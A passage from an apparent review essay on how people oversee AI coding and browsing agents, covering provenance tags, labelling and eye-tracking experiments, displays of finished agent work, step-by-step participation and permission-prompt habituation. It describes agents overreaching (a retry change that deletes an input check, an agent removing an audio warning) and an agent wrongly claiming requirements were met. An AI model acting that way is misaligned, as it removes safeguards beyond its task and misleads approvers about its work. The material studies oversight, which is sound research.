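AI-written code may also look more uniform than human-written code. Human authors who are tired or unsure often leave signs of it, such as a clumsy name or an apologetic comment, and experienced reviewers slow down when they see them. If an agent writes its mistakes in the same tidy style as everything else, reviewers lose those cues. None of these experiments measured how much reviewers depend on such cues.

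Kamalı and colleagues point out that there is also more code to review. An agent could presumably split a 2,000-line change into ten in minutes. That removes much of the old objection that splitting takes too much of the author's time, but the reviewer still has four hours of reading to do.

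## Experiments on labelling AI-written code and recording who changed what

A reviewer who has one hour to do four hours of reading must choose which lines to read closely. Provenance markers, which label content that came from an AI system, might help with that choice. The reviewer can also use a fuller record to see what the agent's user asked for and who is responsible for the result. Researchers have focused most on attention, which they can measure with eye trackers.

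### Ways of recording provenance

The simplest record is a line in the commit message, the description that developers save with each set of edits. For the retry change, it might look like this:

```text
Retry invoice requests after network errors

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
```

"LLM" stands for large language model, and the last line names the person who vouches for the change. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adopted the "Assisted-by" line in a policy that shipped with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). At first, contributors had to name the agent and the model version. Brauner (2026) replaced both with "LLM" in a July patch titled *coding-assistants*, arguing that model names gave proprietary companies free advertising and added little or no useful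 information.

Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that by October an invitation-only summit of about 30 kernel developers had agreed to drop the tag. Only 1,884 of 18,533 changesets (about 10%) in the development cycle for version 7.3 carried it, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use LLMs. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others knew about it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. The current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag, but it still forbids AI agents to sign off on changes and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code.

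With so few tags in use, a missing one meant very little. Let *s* be the share of changes that had AI help and *t* the share with a tag, and assume that nobody tags purely human work. Then:

share of untagged changes that had AI help = (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

If 10% of all changes are tagged as AI-assisted but half actually had AI help, then 44% of the untagged changes had AI help. If 90% of all changes had AI help, that share rises to 89%. Maintainers couldn't do much about the missing tags because, as one message to the kernel's mailing list pointed out, a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise.

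A single line for a whole change also doesn't show how a person and a model divided the work. During the same debate, another developer asked how much help should require the tag, since one person may submit whatever the model produced on the first try and another may review it carefully first. One proposal, which Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes in a reply on the list, was to add what the model had done, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". That would help a reviewer somewhat, for instance by showing that the same model wrote both the code and the tests. Passing tests are then weaker evidence, because both may contain the same misunderstanding. But the reviewer still couldn't tell which lines came from the model.

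A block label is a pair of comments, one before and one after the AI-written code. It solves that problem until somebody edits or copies the code. If Ana rewrites half the loop, the comments still mark all of it as AI-written. If she copies three lines into another file, the copied lines have no label.

The finest records link each line to the agent session and instruction that produced it. Agent Trace and Git AI are two open projects that aim to keep records like this. Git, the version-control program that most developers use, already stores which commit last changed each line, but it doesn't separate an agent's edits from those of the person who commits them. Suppose the agent makes the retry change and Ana then raises the number of attempts from three to five. A line record might contain these entries:

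| Line | Last changed by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `for attempt in range(5):` | Ana | She changed one digit of the agent's line |
| `response = http.get(...)` | Agent | It indented a line that a person wrote |
| `time.sleep(2 ** attempt)` | Agent | It wrote the line from scratch |

A tool that records only the last editor of each line would credit Ana with the loop and the agent with the network request, which is backwards. Keeping each line's full history would help, but someone would still have to decide how much human editing makes an AI-written line count as human-written.

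The table omits the deleted input check, even though that deletion is the unwanted part of the change. Neither a record of who wrote the current lines nor a comment around new code can cover a line that no longer exists. To help an approver here, an interface would have to attach provenance to every edit in the diff, including deletions.

### The same code with and without a label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tested labels that mark blocks of code as AI-made on 32 practitioners from 20 organizations. Participants reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. The code came from two popular open-source projects as they stood before October 2021, ahead of the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. People had therefore written all of it, but the researchers labelled some blocks as AI-made. Each participant saw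 two files with labels and two without, and the researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a block labelled and others saw the same block unlabelled.

The label was a comment naming a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, along with a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The code editor also highlighted the label and the block. An eye tracker recorded fixations (pauses of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot) and saccades (the jumps between them). Total fixation time measures how long someone looked at a block. Khojah and colleagues used the length of the jumps to measure thoroughness, assuming that people who read line by line make shorter jumps than people who skim.

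Participants looked at labelled blocks for longer. The estimated effect in the researchers' statistical model was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.56). Taken alone, that corresponds to about 39% more time (9% to 75%), but the effect varied a lot between blocks and was negligible for very short ones. The label added about 5 seconds for a six-line block that took 15 seconds on average, and 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line block. The length of the jumps hardly changed (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Khojah and colleagues concluded that people reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly.

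The second half of that conclusion depends heavily on jump length. Someone who reads a block twice at the same pace doubles their fixation time without changing the length of their jumps, and they may find the bug on the second reading. The files contained seeded defects, such as wrong variables and faulty checks, but the researchers told participants that they wouldn't assess performance. They also didn't count who found which defects, so the experiment provides no direct evidence on catch rate.

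The extra time probably helps a little. In the change-size experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found about one more defect per 15 minutes of review. At that rate, an extra 15 seconds would find a sixtieth of a defect. This estimate is crude, because time spent on the right block should help more than time spread over a whole review.

It's also uncertain whether people looked longer because they believed AI had written the code. The labelled version came with a highlight and a prompt, and the comparison version had no label. People may look longer at any highlighted block, and comparing code with a prompt takes time whoever wrote the code. An identical label naming a human author would have separated these explanations.

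In the exit interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed what they looked for, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected its logic to be sound and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One of the more trusting participants, a test manager, thought that people make more logical errors and AI causes more quality problems. In the retry example, a reviewer who trusted AI more would be checking names and formatting, and could miss the removal of the input check.

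Linux developers ran into the same gap. An earlier version of the kernel's policy gave the tag's purpose as tracking AI's changing role in development, which didn't tell reviewers what to do with tagged patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted the tag so that he could review AI-assisted patches accordingly. Replying on the mailing list, Layton (2026) asked whether that meant giving such patches extra review or ignoring them. Kroah-Hartman later came to support removing the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

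A label would probably help reviewers more if it included something specific to check, like the one-sentence security instruction that Braz and colleagues tested. For example, "AI-generated: check what this change removes" might work similarly.

### Code or tests

Two earlier eye-tracking studies also suggest that knowing a machine wrote the code changes where people look. Bertram and colleagues published *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* in 2020, before language models wrote much code. As Khojah and colleagues describe it, reviewers who believed that a patch was machine-generated shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. As in the newer study, the length of their eye jumps didn't change significantly.

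One label drew people away from the code and the other kept them on it for longer. This may be because Khojah and colleagues left out tests to focus on how people read code, so their participants had no tests to turn to. One participant said that at work they would glance at AI code to "see if it is doing something absolutely stupid" and otherwise depend on the test cases.

Labels could make silent defects harder to catch if they do lead reviewers to look at the tests. In the retry example, a reviewer reading the tests would have to notice that no test uses a malformed invoice number, which is arguably harder than noticing two deleted lines in the diff.

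In 2024, Tang and colleagues studied developers as they validated and repaired code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those who knew Copilot had written the code searched more and moved their eyes more often between code and comments. These effects may not carry over to approvers, because an approver can click a button without working out how the code behaves, which someone repairing it has to do.

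A more decisive trial would use realistic diffs with seeded defects, including deletions and overreach, and would count both catches and false alarms. It would need nearly 400 reviews with the label and as many without to detect a rise in catch rate from 50% to 60%, assuming one defect per review and the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Khojah and colleagues had 32 participants, so they would have struggled to detect a rise of that size even if they had scored the defects.

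### The instruction as a review aid

Khojah and colleagues included the prompt mainly to make the label look realistic, but it was one of the label's more useful parts. Fourteen participants said they had used it. Five treated it as a requirement the code had to meet, seven as documentation that helped them understand the code, and two as both.

The people who treated the prompt as a requirement looked back and forth between it and the code. They had a mismatch to find in one labelled function, where the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin but the description inside the function mentioned Fahrenheit. One engineer reported pointing out a discrepancy and asking the author whether they had really intended the code. People who treated the prompt as documentation usually read it first and then went through the code, looking back less often.

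Reading the prompt as a requirement seems much better for catching overreach than reading it as documentation. With "retry the invoice request when the network fails" next to the diff, a reviewer can check whether the prompt calls for each edit, and would quickly see that it doesn't call for deleting the input check. Someone who reads the prompt as documentation learns that the code performs retries, sees retries in the diff and may be satisfied. An interface could encourage reviewers to treat the prompt as a requirement by asking them to mark any edit it doesn't explain.

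This should help a second reviewer more than the person who wrote the prompt, who already knows what they asked for. It helps less when the prompt is vague. An instruction to "clean up the invoice code" could justify almost any deletion, and one participant in the experiment commented in their review that the prompt was unclear.

Real sessions are also longer than the one-line prompts in the experiment. An agent may receive thirty messages over an afternoon, some reversing earlier ones, and the sentence that explains a deletion may be in the nineteenth. Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping the whole conversation as metadata that reviewers can open, rather than as comments in the code. This avoids clutter, but many reviewers probably won't open it under time pressure. A reasonable compromise would be to show the most relevant instruction by default and the rest on request, provided the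 tool can match each edit to the instruction that led to it. If nobody kept the conversation, a model can try to infer the intent from the code, but the reviewer is then checking the code against a guess.

### Who answers for the change

The kernel's sign-off line names someone a reviewer could ask about the missing input check, which an AI label by itself doesn't do. That may be why the developers kept the sign-off when they dropped the AI tag. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, argued in October that contributors must understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. But a sign-off isn't evidence of understanding, because Ana can add her name to the retry change without having read it.

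A sign-off also doesn't settle who should check the code. Participants in the labelling experiment disagreed about whether the original developer or the reviewer was responsible for verifying AI-generated code. If each assumes the other has done it, the pull request ends up with both names on it even though neither person checked the code. An interface could reduce this risk by recording what each person examined, such as which files they opened, alongside their approval.

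Change attribution records who or what made each edit and at whose request. It becomes more useful when several people direct agents within one pull request. A reviewer who doubts an edit, such as the removal of a check, can ask the person whose instruction led to it. That person may not know the answer either, but they can at least say whether they wanted the check removed.

Approvers need this information before they decide, while people investigating a failure need it months later. The kernel developers' new arrangement helps only approvers, because the developers suggested describing AI use in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and agreed that it needn't go into the permanent changelog. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will be able to tell easily whether LLM-generated code introduced them. The objection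 is fair, although tagging a tenth of changes wouldn't have answered that question either.

### When most code has a label

Labels direct attention by making some code stand out, so they should have less effect as AI-written code becomes the norm. Suppose a reviewer has a fixed amount of time and spends 60% more time on a labelled line than on an unlabelled one, the largest effect in the experiment. The figures below compare the time per line with what it would be without labels.

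| Share of lines with a label | Time per labelled line | Time per unlabelled line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% more | 6% less |
| 50% | 23% more | 23% less |
| 90% | 4% more | 35% less |

When nine lines in ten have a label and total review time stays the same, AI-written code gets almost no extra attention and human-written code gets about a third less. Giving every labelled line the full 60% extra attention would make the whole review take 54% longer. Habituation would probably shrink the effect further, since the label would appear on nearly every screen, whereas participants in the experiment saw it in only two files, within an hour.

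One kernel developer, Thomas Gleixner, half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and another said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. The idea makes some sense, because when most code is AI-written, labelling the exceptions is more informative. But nobody can verify a claim to have used no AI, and contributors who want a maintainer's time would have a reason to make one.

If AI-written code becomes universal, a plain "AI-generated" label will be close to useless, while a record of the prompt and who requested the change will matter more. A reviewer can still compare each change with its prompt and see who asked for it.

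### Bias against labelled code

The opposite worry is that labels lead reviewers to reject sound changes. There is some evidence of a double standard. A game developer in the labelling experiment said they would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but the same complexity in an AI-written function would immediately look strange. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies in which developers trusted human-written patches more, and describes a preference for such patches in the study by Bertram and colleagues.

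Trust ratings and gaze data don't show whether labels lead people to reject more good code. Participants in the labelling experiment chose whether to approve each file, comment on it or request changes, but Khojah and colleagues don't report whether labels affected those choices.

Yabesi and colleagues gave 37 students six Java patches and varied each patch's stated priority and author, who was either a senior developer at $100 an hour or a less experienced one at $40. The students distributed their attention differently depending on the author, but their performance didn't differ significantly. They rated high-priority patches as better, even though the researchers had controlled for quality. Priority didn't affect whether they accepted a patch, however. The results may not carry over to AI labels, because these labels described people and urgency and the participants were students. But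 they suggest that a label can change how people look at code and what they think of it without changing what they approve.

The students didn't notice these influences on themselves, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys on the subject. One such survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that 239 practitioners generally didn't treat AI authorship as sufficient grounds for rejection. People may sincerely hold that view and still read AI-labelled code less charitably.

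Some extra suspicion of labelled code could also be justified. In the earlier worked example, 1% of changes were unwanted, and only about one in seven of the approver's rejections was right. If 5% of AI-labelled changes were unwanted, nearly half of the same approver's rejections of labelled code would be right, so it would make sense to object to that code on weaker grounds. If labelled code is no worse than the rest, the extra suspicion only produces more false alarms.

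To find out which situation it is in, a project needs reasonably complete records of where changes came from and which ones later proved unwanted. Voluntary tags are a poor basis for the comparison, because people who disclose AI use may also be the ones who check its output. Torvalds argued in January 2026 that people who send low-quality AI patches don't label them. If so, stricter treatment of labelled changes would fall mainly on careful contributors and give them a reason to stop labelling. Records that the tool creates automatically would avoid much of this problem, as long as contributors leave the recording switched on.

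## Experiments on how an agent's finished work is shown

An approver who knows which agent made a change and who requested it still has to decide whether to accept it. By then the agent has usually finished, and the approver sees some mix of test results, a summary, a trace and a diff. Researchers have recently begun testing these displays with work done by agents instead of people. Most of the experiments are small, and few count how many known faults people catch.

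### When the checks pass

After their interviews about careless acceptance, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment on silent defects. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write six short functions. The researchers chose the agent's code in advance. It was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. They couldn't hand over a function until it passed the checks, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

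Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

People caught some defects far more often than others. One function had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, while testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. 9 of 12 people fixed this defect. Another function had to merge overlapping classes in a room's timetable, but the agent's version also merged back-to-back classes, and only 1 of 12 people fixed that.

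The researchers also traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the passing check alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
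| Recognized the defect through a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed it without a targeted test | 2 |

In most of the misses, people did some checking. The largest group did something that resembled verification, such as asking the agent to check its own code, but had no specific idea of what could be wrong, which is still mostly passive acceptance. The four people who noticed a defect but couldn't repair it would have done better with an ordinary approval interface, where they could have rejected the work. Counting those cases as catches would raise the catch rate to 45%.

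Participants spent 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so five more minutes of review wouldn't necessarily have been enough to catch the missed defects. People who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A product that judged approvers' attention by their clicks and keystrokes could easily rate careful reviewers as less attentive than careless ones. Eye movements, which the labelling experiments relied on, didn't reliably distinguish catches from misses either.

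Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. The catch rate then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. People were no more likely to check beyond the required minimum, but they were better at targeting their checks and interpreting what they found. This fits the visual-search studies in which feedback raised detection. But everyone got the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions", a reason for vigilance that people don't have in ordinary work.

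Real catch rates could be higher or lower than 39%. The agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks, and defects that frequent should have been easier to catch than rare ones. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to deserve much effort. The researchers also don't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so the catch rate can't be compared with a false alarm rate.

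### Why a pass is persuasive

Relying on a passing check is often reasonable. Let *d* be the share of an agent's changes that contain a defect, and *v* the share of those defects that the checks reveal. If the checks never fail a sound change, then:

share of passing changes with a defect = *d*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *dv*)

If an agent gets 10% of its changes wrong and the checks catch 80% of the defects, about 2% of the changes that pass have a defect. Someone who works with that agent for a few months will learn that a pass nearly always means the code is fine.

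In the experiment, the agent's first version was defective two-thirds of the time and the checks revealed half of the defects, so half of the versions that passed were wrong. Participants saw the same kind of message that is reliable in the other case, and they could not tell from it how reliable it was. One participant said they assumed the solution was correct once the test cases and the pre-merge check had passed.

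A pass also means that any remaining defects are ones the checks can't detect, so running the same checks again adds nothing. Knowing what the checks left out is more useful. One participant noticed that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior", tried it and found the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should make clear what a passing check establishes and show which requirements haven't been tested. In the retry example, that would mean replacing "all tests passed" with "all tests passed; none uses an invoice number containing letters or symbols". They didn't test this suggestion, but it seems a good one if the tool can identify which untested cases matter, because a list of fifty would be easy to ignore.

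### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success may be enough to make it lapse again. Their participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The 11 cases came from six people. Different tasks also appeared in different positions, and the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The gap remained significant after adjustment for each task's average, but each average was based on only about 12 attempts.

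The broader before-and-after comparison shows no effect. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects when the task came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% when it came after. (The overall 40% implies 14 catches, but the separate counts add up to 13, so one of the figures is slightly off.) This comparison is also confounded, because each person had the same order of conditions in both rounds. In the second round, even the "before" cases therefore came after an earlier visible failure and a report on the first three solutions.

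The catch rate was 50% straight after a failure, against 39% before one. If failure sharpened attention, the rise should be larger, and this one could easily be chance. The 1 in 11 result is more striking, but it would take a larger experiment to tell whether it reflects a real lapse or six people who happened to do badly.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

An agent's own account of its work gives the approver a different kind of reassurance than tests do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft, with 12 people in each, on how to present the trace of the browsing agent Magentic-UI.

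The original trace lists every action, with screenshots and occasional summaries. In the first study, participants asked the agent questions such as how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that question ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

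For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter views by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Clicking a box opened the relevant screenshots.
- The citation view gave the answer in a short paragraph, with a justification and an outline of the process. Underlined phrases linked to the evidence.
- The specification view had a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, and a list of assumptions that the agent had made, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests.

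Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| View | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification view did best, but each view had its own questions, which may explain some of the difference. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. Participants' explanations are perhaps more informative than their scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows the steps but not how well the agent carried them out. A box labelled "look up ticket price" looks the same whether or not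 the agent read the right price, and a flowchart of the retry change would look just as sensible.

People also struggled when a view showed too little of the process, and they went back to the full trace most often with the specification view. The final interface therefore kept the full trace and added highlights, requirements and assumptions, all linked to the steps and screenshots that supported them. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing and a red X if the evidence contradicted it.

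Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. The effect sizes here are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. About 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it with the new interface than with the original (g = 0.85).

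The published percentages and averages also make it possible to work out the underlying counts:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

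The new interface didn't raise the catch rate. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The time saving is also uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. Across all answers, people were only about 12 seconds faster.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original interface, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. That matters because doubt can prompt someone to look again or ask a colleague. However, people accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface, and the interval for this effect (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero, so a larger study might find a much smaller effect.

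Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. The researchers added the marks by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green mark, which made the claim more persuasive. One participant complained that the display seemed completely certain and didn't show how confident the system was. Showing each requirement beside the evidence and letting the approver decide whether it is met might be better, though it would probably take longer.

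The list of assumptions looks like the more promising half of the specification. Some participants used it to find errors, and it covers choices that nobody mentioned in the request. In the retry example, a line reading "assumed that callers already check the invoice number" would lead the approver straight to the deletion. But to list an assumption, the agent, or another model reading its trace, has to recognize that the agent made one. The researchers wrote these lists themselves, and an automatically generated list could easily miss the assumption that matters.

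### Showing the rule behind a change

A line diff has a similar problem to a long trace when one decision changes hundreds of places. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) propose a semantic diff, which shows the formula or rule behind a change instead of every altered cell. Their agent, Pista, works inside Microsoft Excel. When Pista fills 500 cells with prices, the user sees one formula, the cells it reads from and the cells it writes to.

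Suppose the formula is this one:

```text
=VLOOKUP(A2, Prices!A:B, 2, TRUE)
```

The formula takes the product code in cell A2 and finds the price in another sheet. `TRUE` allows an approximate match, so a product missing from the price list may get its neighbor's price. If the interface only highlighted the 500 new prices, they would all look plausible, and the user would have to check them one at a time. When the interface shows the formula, the user can object to the single word `TRUE`. The user still has to know what `TRUE` does, which is one reason Pista also explains each step in plain language.

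The semantic diff suits spreadsheets unusually well because a formula determines the values exactly. Showing the formula in place of 500 results loses very little if the agent used it throughout. Sabouri and colleagues would like to extend the semantic diff to code, where it would show the function or design decision behind an edit. But a person or model would then have to describe the decision, and the description can leave things out. For example, "Tries the request up to three times" accurately describes the retry change but doesn't mention the deleted check.

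In one experiment, 16 people, mostly graduate students, each did one spreadsheet task with Pista and another with a stripped-down version that made its changes directly and then summarized them. Participants found it easier to identify formula changes with Pista. They also explained what the agent had done more fully, making an average of 4.38 relevant points with Pista and 2.94 with the stripped-down version.

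The results on the work itself were much closer. Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with Pista and 50% without. Sessions averaged 2.12 detected issues with Pista and 1.75 without, but these counts include issues that the tool detected, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. The researchers planted no faults, so we can't calculate what share of faults participants caught. Only six of the 16 people used the feature that displays formulas and data ranges, so the experiment provides little evidence about semantic diffs. Some other part of Pista may have produced the better explanations.

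*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for larger programs that draws a diagram of a program's components and the connections between them. After an agent changes the program, the tool compares the new diagram with the old one and colors whatever the agent added, modified or removed. Users can start with the whole system and zoom in to individual components.

Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week, and some found unwanted changes with it. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility app more robust. A "−1" in the summary of changes led the developer to discover that the agent had overreached by removing an audio warning. Another had asked for a web application to be split into modules. The map showed no new components, so the developer was suspicious before running the code, which turned out to be broken.

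These developers might have found the same problems in an ordinary diff. The study had no comparison group, and Sahni and colleagues say they can't separate Rasoi's value from that of file-level diffs or written summaries. The coding agent also produces the map's data, so its mistakes about its own change may carry over into the map. The map also leaves out detail by design, so the retry change would probably appear as one modified component, with no sign that a check had disappeared. Rasoi therefore seems more useful for deciding which parts of a 2,000-line change to read than as a substitute for reading them.

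Ten of the 12 developers said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the program, while only two said it made them trust the agent more. For an oversight tool, this is probably better than the reverse. But Sahni and colleagues didn't test whether the developers' understanding was correct, and the new Microsoft interface made people more confident without making them better at finding errors.

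### Taking part or reviewing afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their experiment. They argue that better tools for reviewing finished work won't produce meaningful oversight, and that people must take part in the agent's decisions as it makes them. They reason that each decision builds on earlier ones. A bad lookup formula is easy to see when the agent has just written it, but ten steps later it is part of a total that looks normal, and the user has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning from the result.

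Pista pauses after each step that changes data or affects later decisions. The user can ask about the step, correct it or continue. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare the two. Fifteen of the 16 participants used the branches. Stopping early helps because a person who finds a problem at the end may have to throw away everything that followed from it.

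The claim that people caught errors they would have missed afterwards is less well supported. It rests on what participants said in interviews, and people are poor judges of what they would have noticed in a situation they didn't experience. The stripped-down version also gave people a finished spreadsheet and a summary, without Pista's formulas, explanations or list of steps, so the study didn't compare taking part with a good review at the end. Pista may have done better because it showed more.

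Being present while the agent works can also make people check less. One participant trusted Pista more because they could see each step, and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues see trust that builds during the work as a benefit, but it helps only if people trust the right steps.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The researchers varied whether people could edit the agent's plan before it started, and whether they could approve or correct each action as it worked. The agent's original plan was flawed in three of the six tasks.

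To measure trust in the plan, He and colleagues asked people whether they believed it would lead to a correct outcome. They counted trust as well placed if someone believed in a plan with the top quality rating or doubted one with a lower rating. They measured trust in the execution similarly, by comparing people's answers with whether the result was correct.

Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution. It didn't help them judge what to trust, possibly because even the wrong plans sounded plausible. It also increased mental effort, reduced people's confidence in their decisions and made some plans worse. Spoiling a good plan by editing it is a kind of false alarm that can't happen when people can only accept or reject a plan.

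This supports part of the argument for participation, since people who can intervene do fix things. But they don't seem to get better at judging whether what remains is right, which an approver needs to know before accepting the result. The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Current agents make fewer planning mistakes, so people have less to repair. Only usage records can show how often people reject plans in real products.

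*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people avoided manipulative website designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data, when working alone and when supervising an agent. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. They could pause a recording or stop the task. People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. With preselected settings, for example, they avoided it 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when supervising.

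However, people were slightly less likely to notice the manipulation when supervising. They tended to look only at whatever the agent was looking at. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Much of the improvement came from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. They can do this without understanding the problem, but they may also stop acceptable work. Each task had only about 11 people per condition, and they watched recordings with nothing at stake.

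Someone who follows an agent step by step may therefore see each step clearly but miss the alternatives. A reviewer who comes in at the end is more likely to ask whether the agent should have taken that approach. The developers who used Rasoi mostly opened it after the agent had finished a substantial change, which was early enough to catch the missing audio warning and the failed split into modules.

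Neither He and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues compared participation with a well-designed review at the end. A fair test would show everyone the same steps, formulas and explanations, with the same seeded defects. Half of the participants would see them one at a time while the agent worked, and the other half would see them all together afterwards.

Until someone runs that test, the better choice probably depends on how easily people can undo the work. A payment needs approval before it happens. Code in a pull request hasn't taken effect yet, so people can still review it at the end, although waiting until then may waste some of the agent's work. Spreadsheets could work the same way if the agent edited a copy and the user approved the differences.

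Participation also has to remain tolerable over long use. Pista's users worked in a single session on tasks designed to take 15 minutes or less, and they may have read each step with some care. Someone who used it all day would have to click the same "continue" button hundreds of times.

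## Experiments on permission prompts and standing rules

Many coding agents use permission prompts, which require much the same click as Pista's "continue" button. People were dismissing repeated security warnings long before agents existed, and researchers have measured how the repetition affects their attention over minutes, days and weeks.

### Warnings that people see every day

People start to pay less attention to a warning after seeing it once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centers dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further after that.

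In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes. Half of the warnings changed between showings, for instance by gaining a red background or a jiggling motion, while the rest stayed the same. People looked at fewer points on the warnings as the week went on, despite some recovery overnight. They habituated more slowly to the warnings that changed.

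To test whether people refuse bad requests, which eye tracking can't show, the same researchers ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students chose and installed three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on those four. About 37% of the 7,248 warnings they saw listed a risky permission.

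Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. When the design kept changing, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of a rejection by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one.

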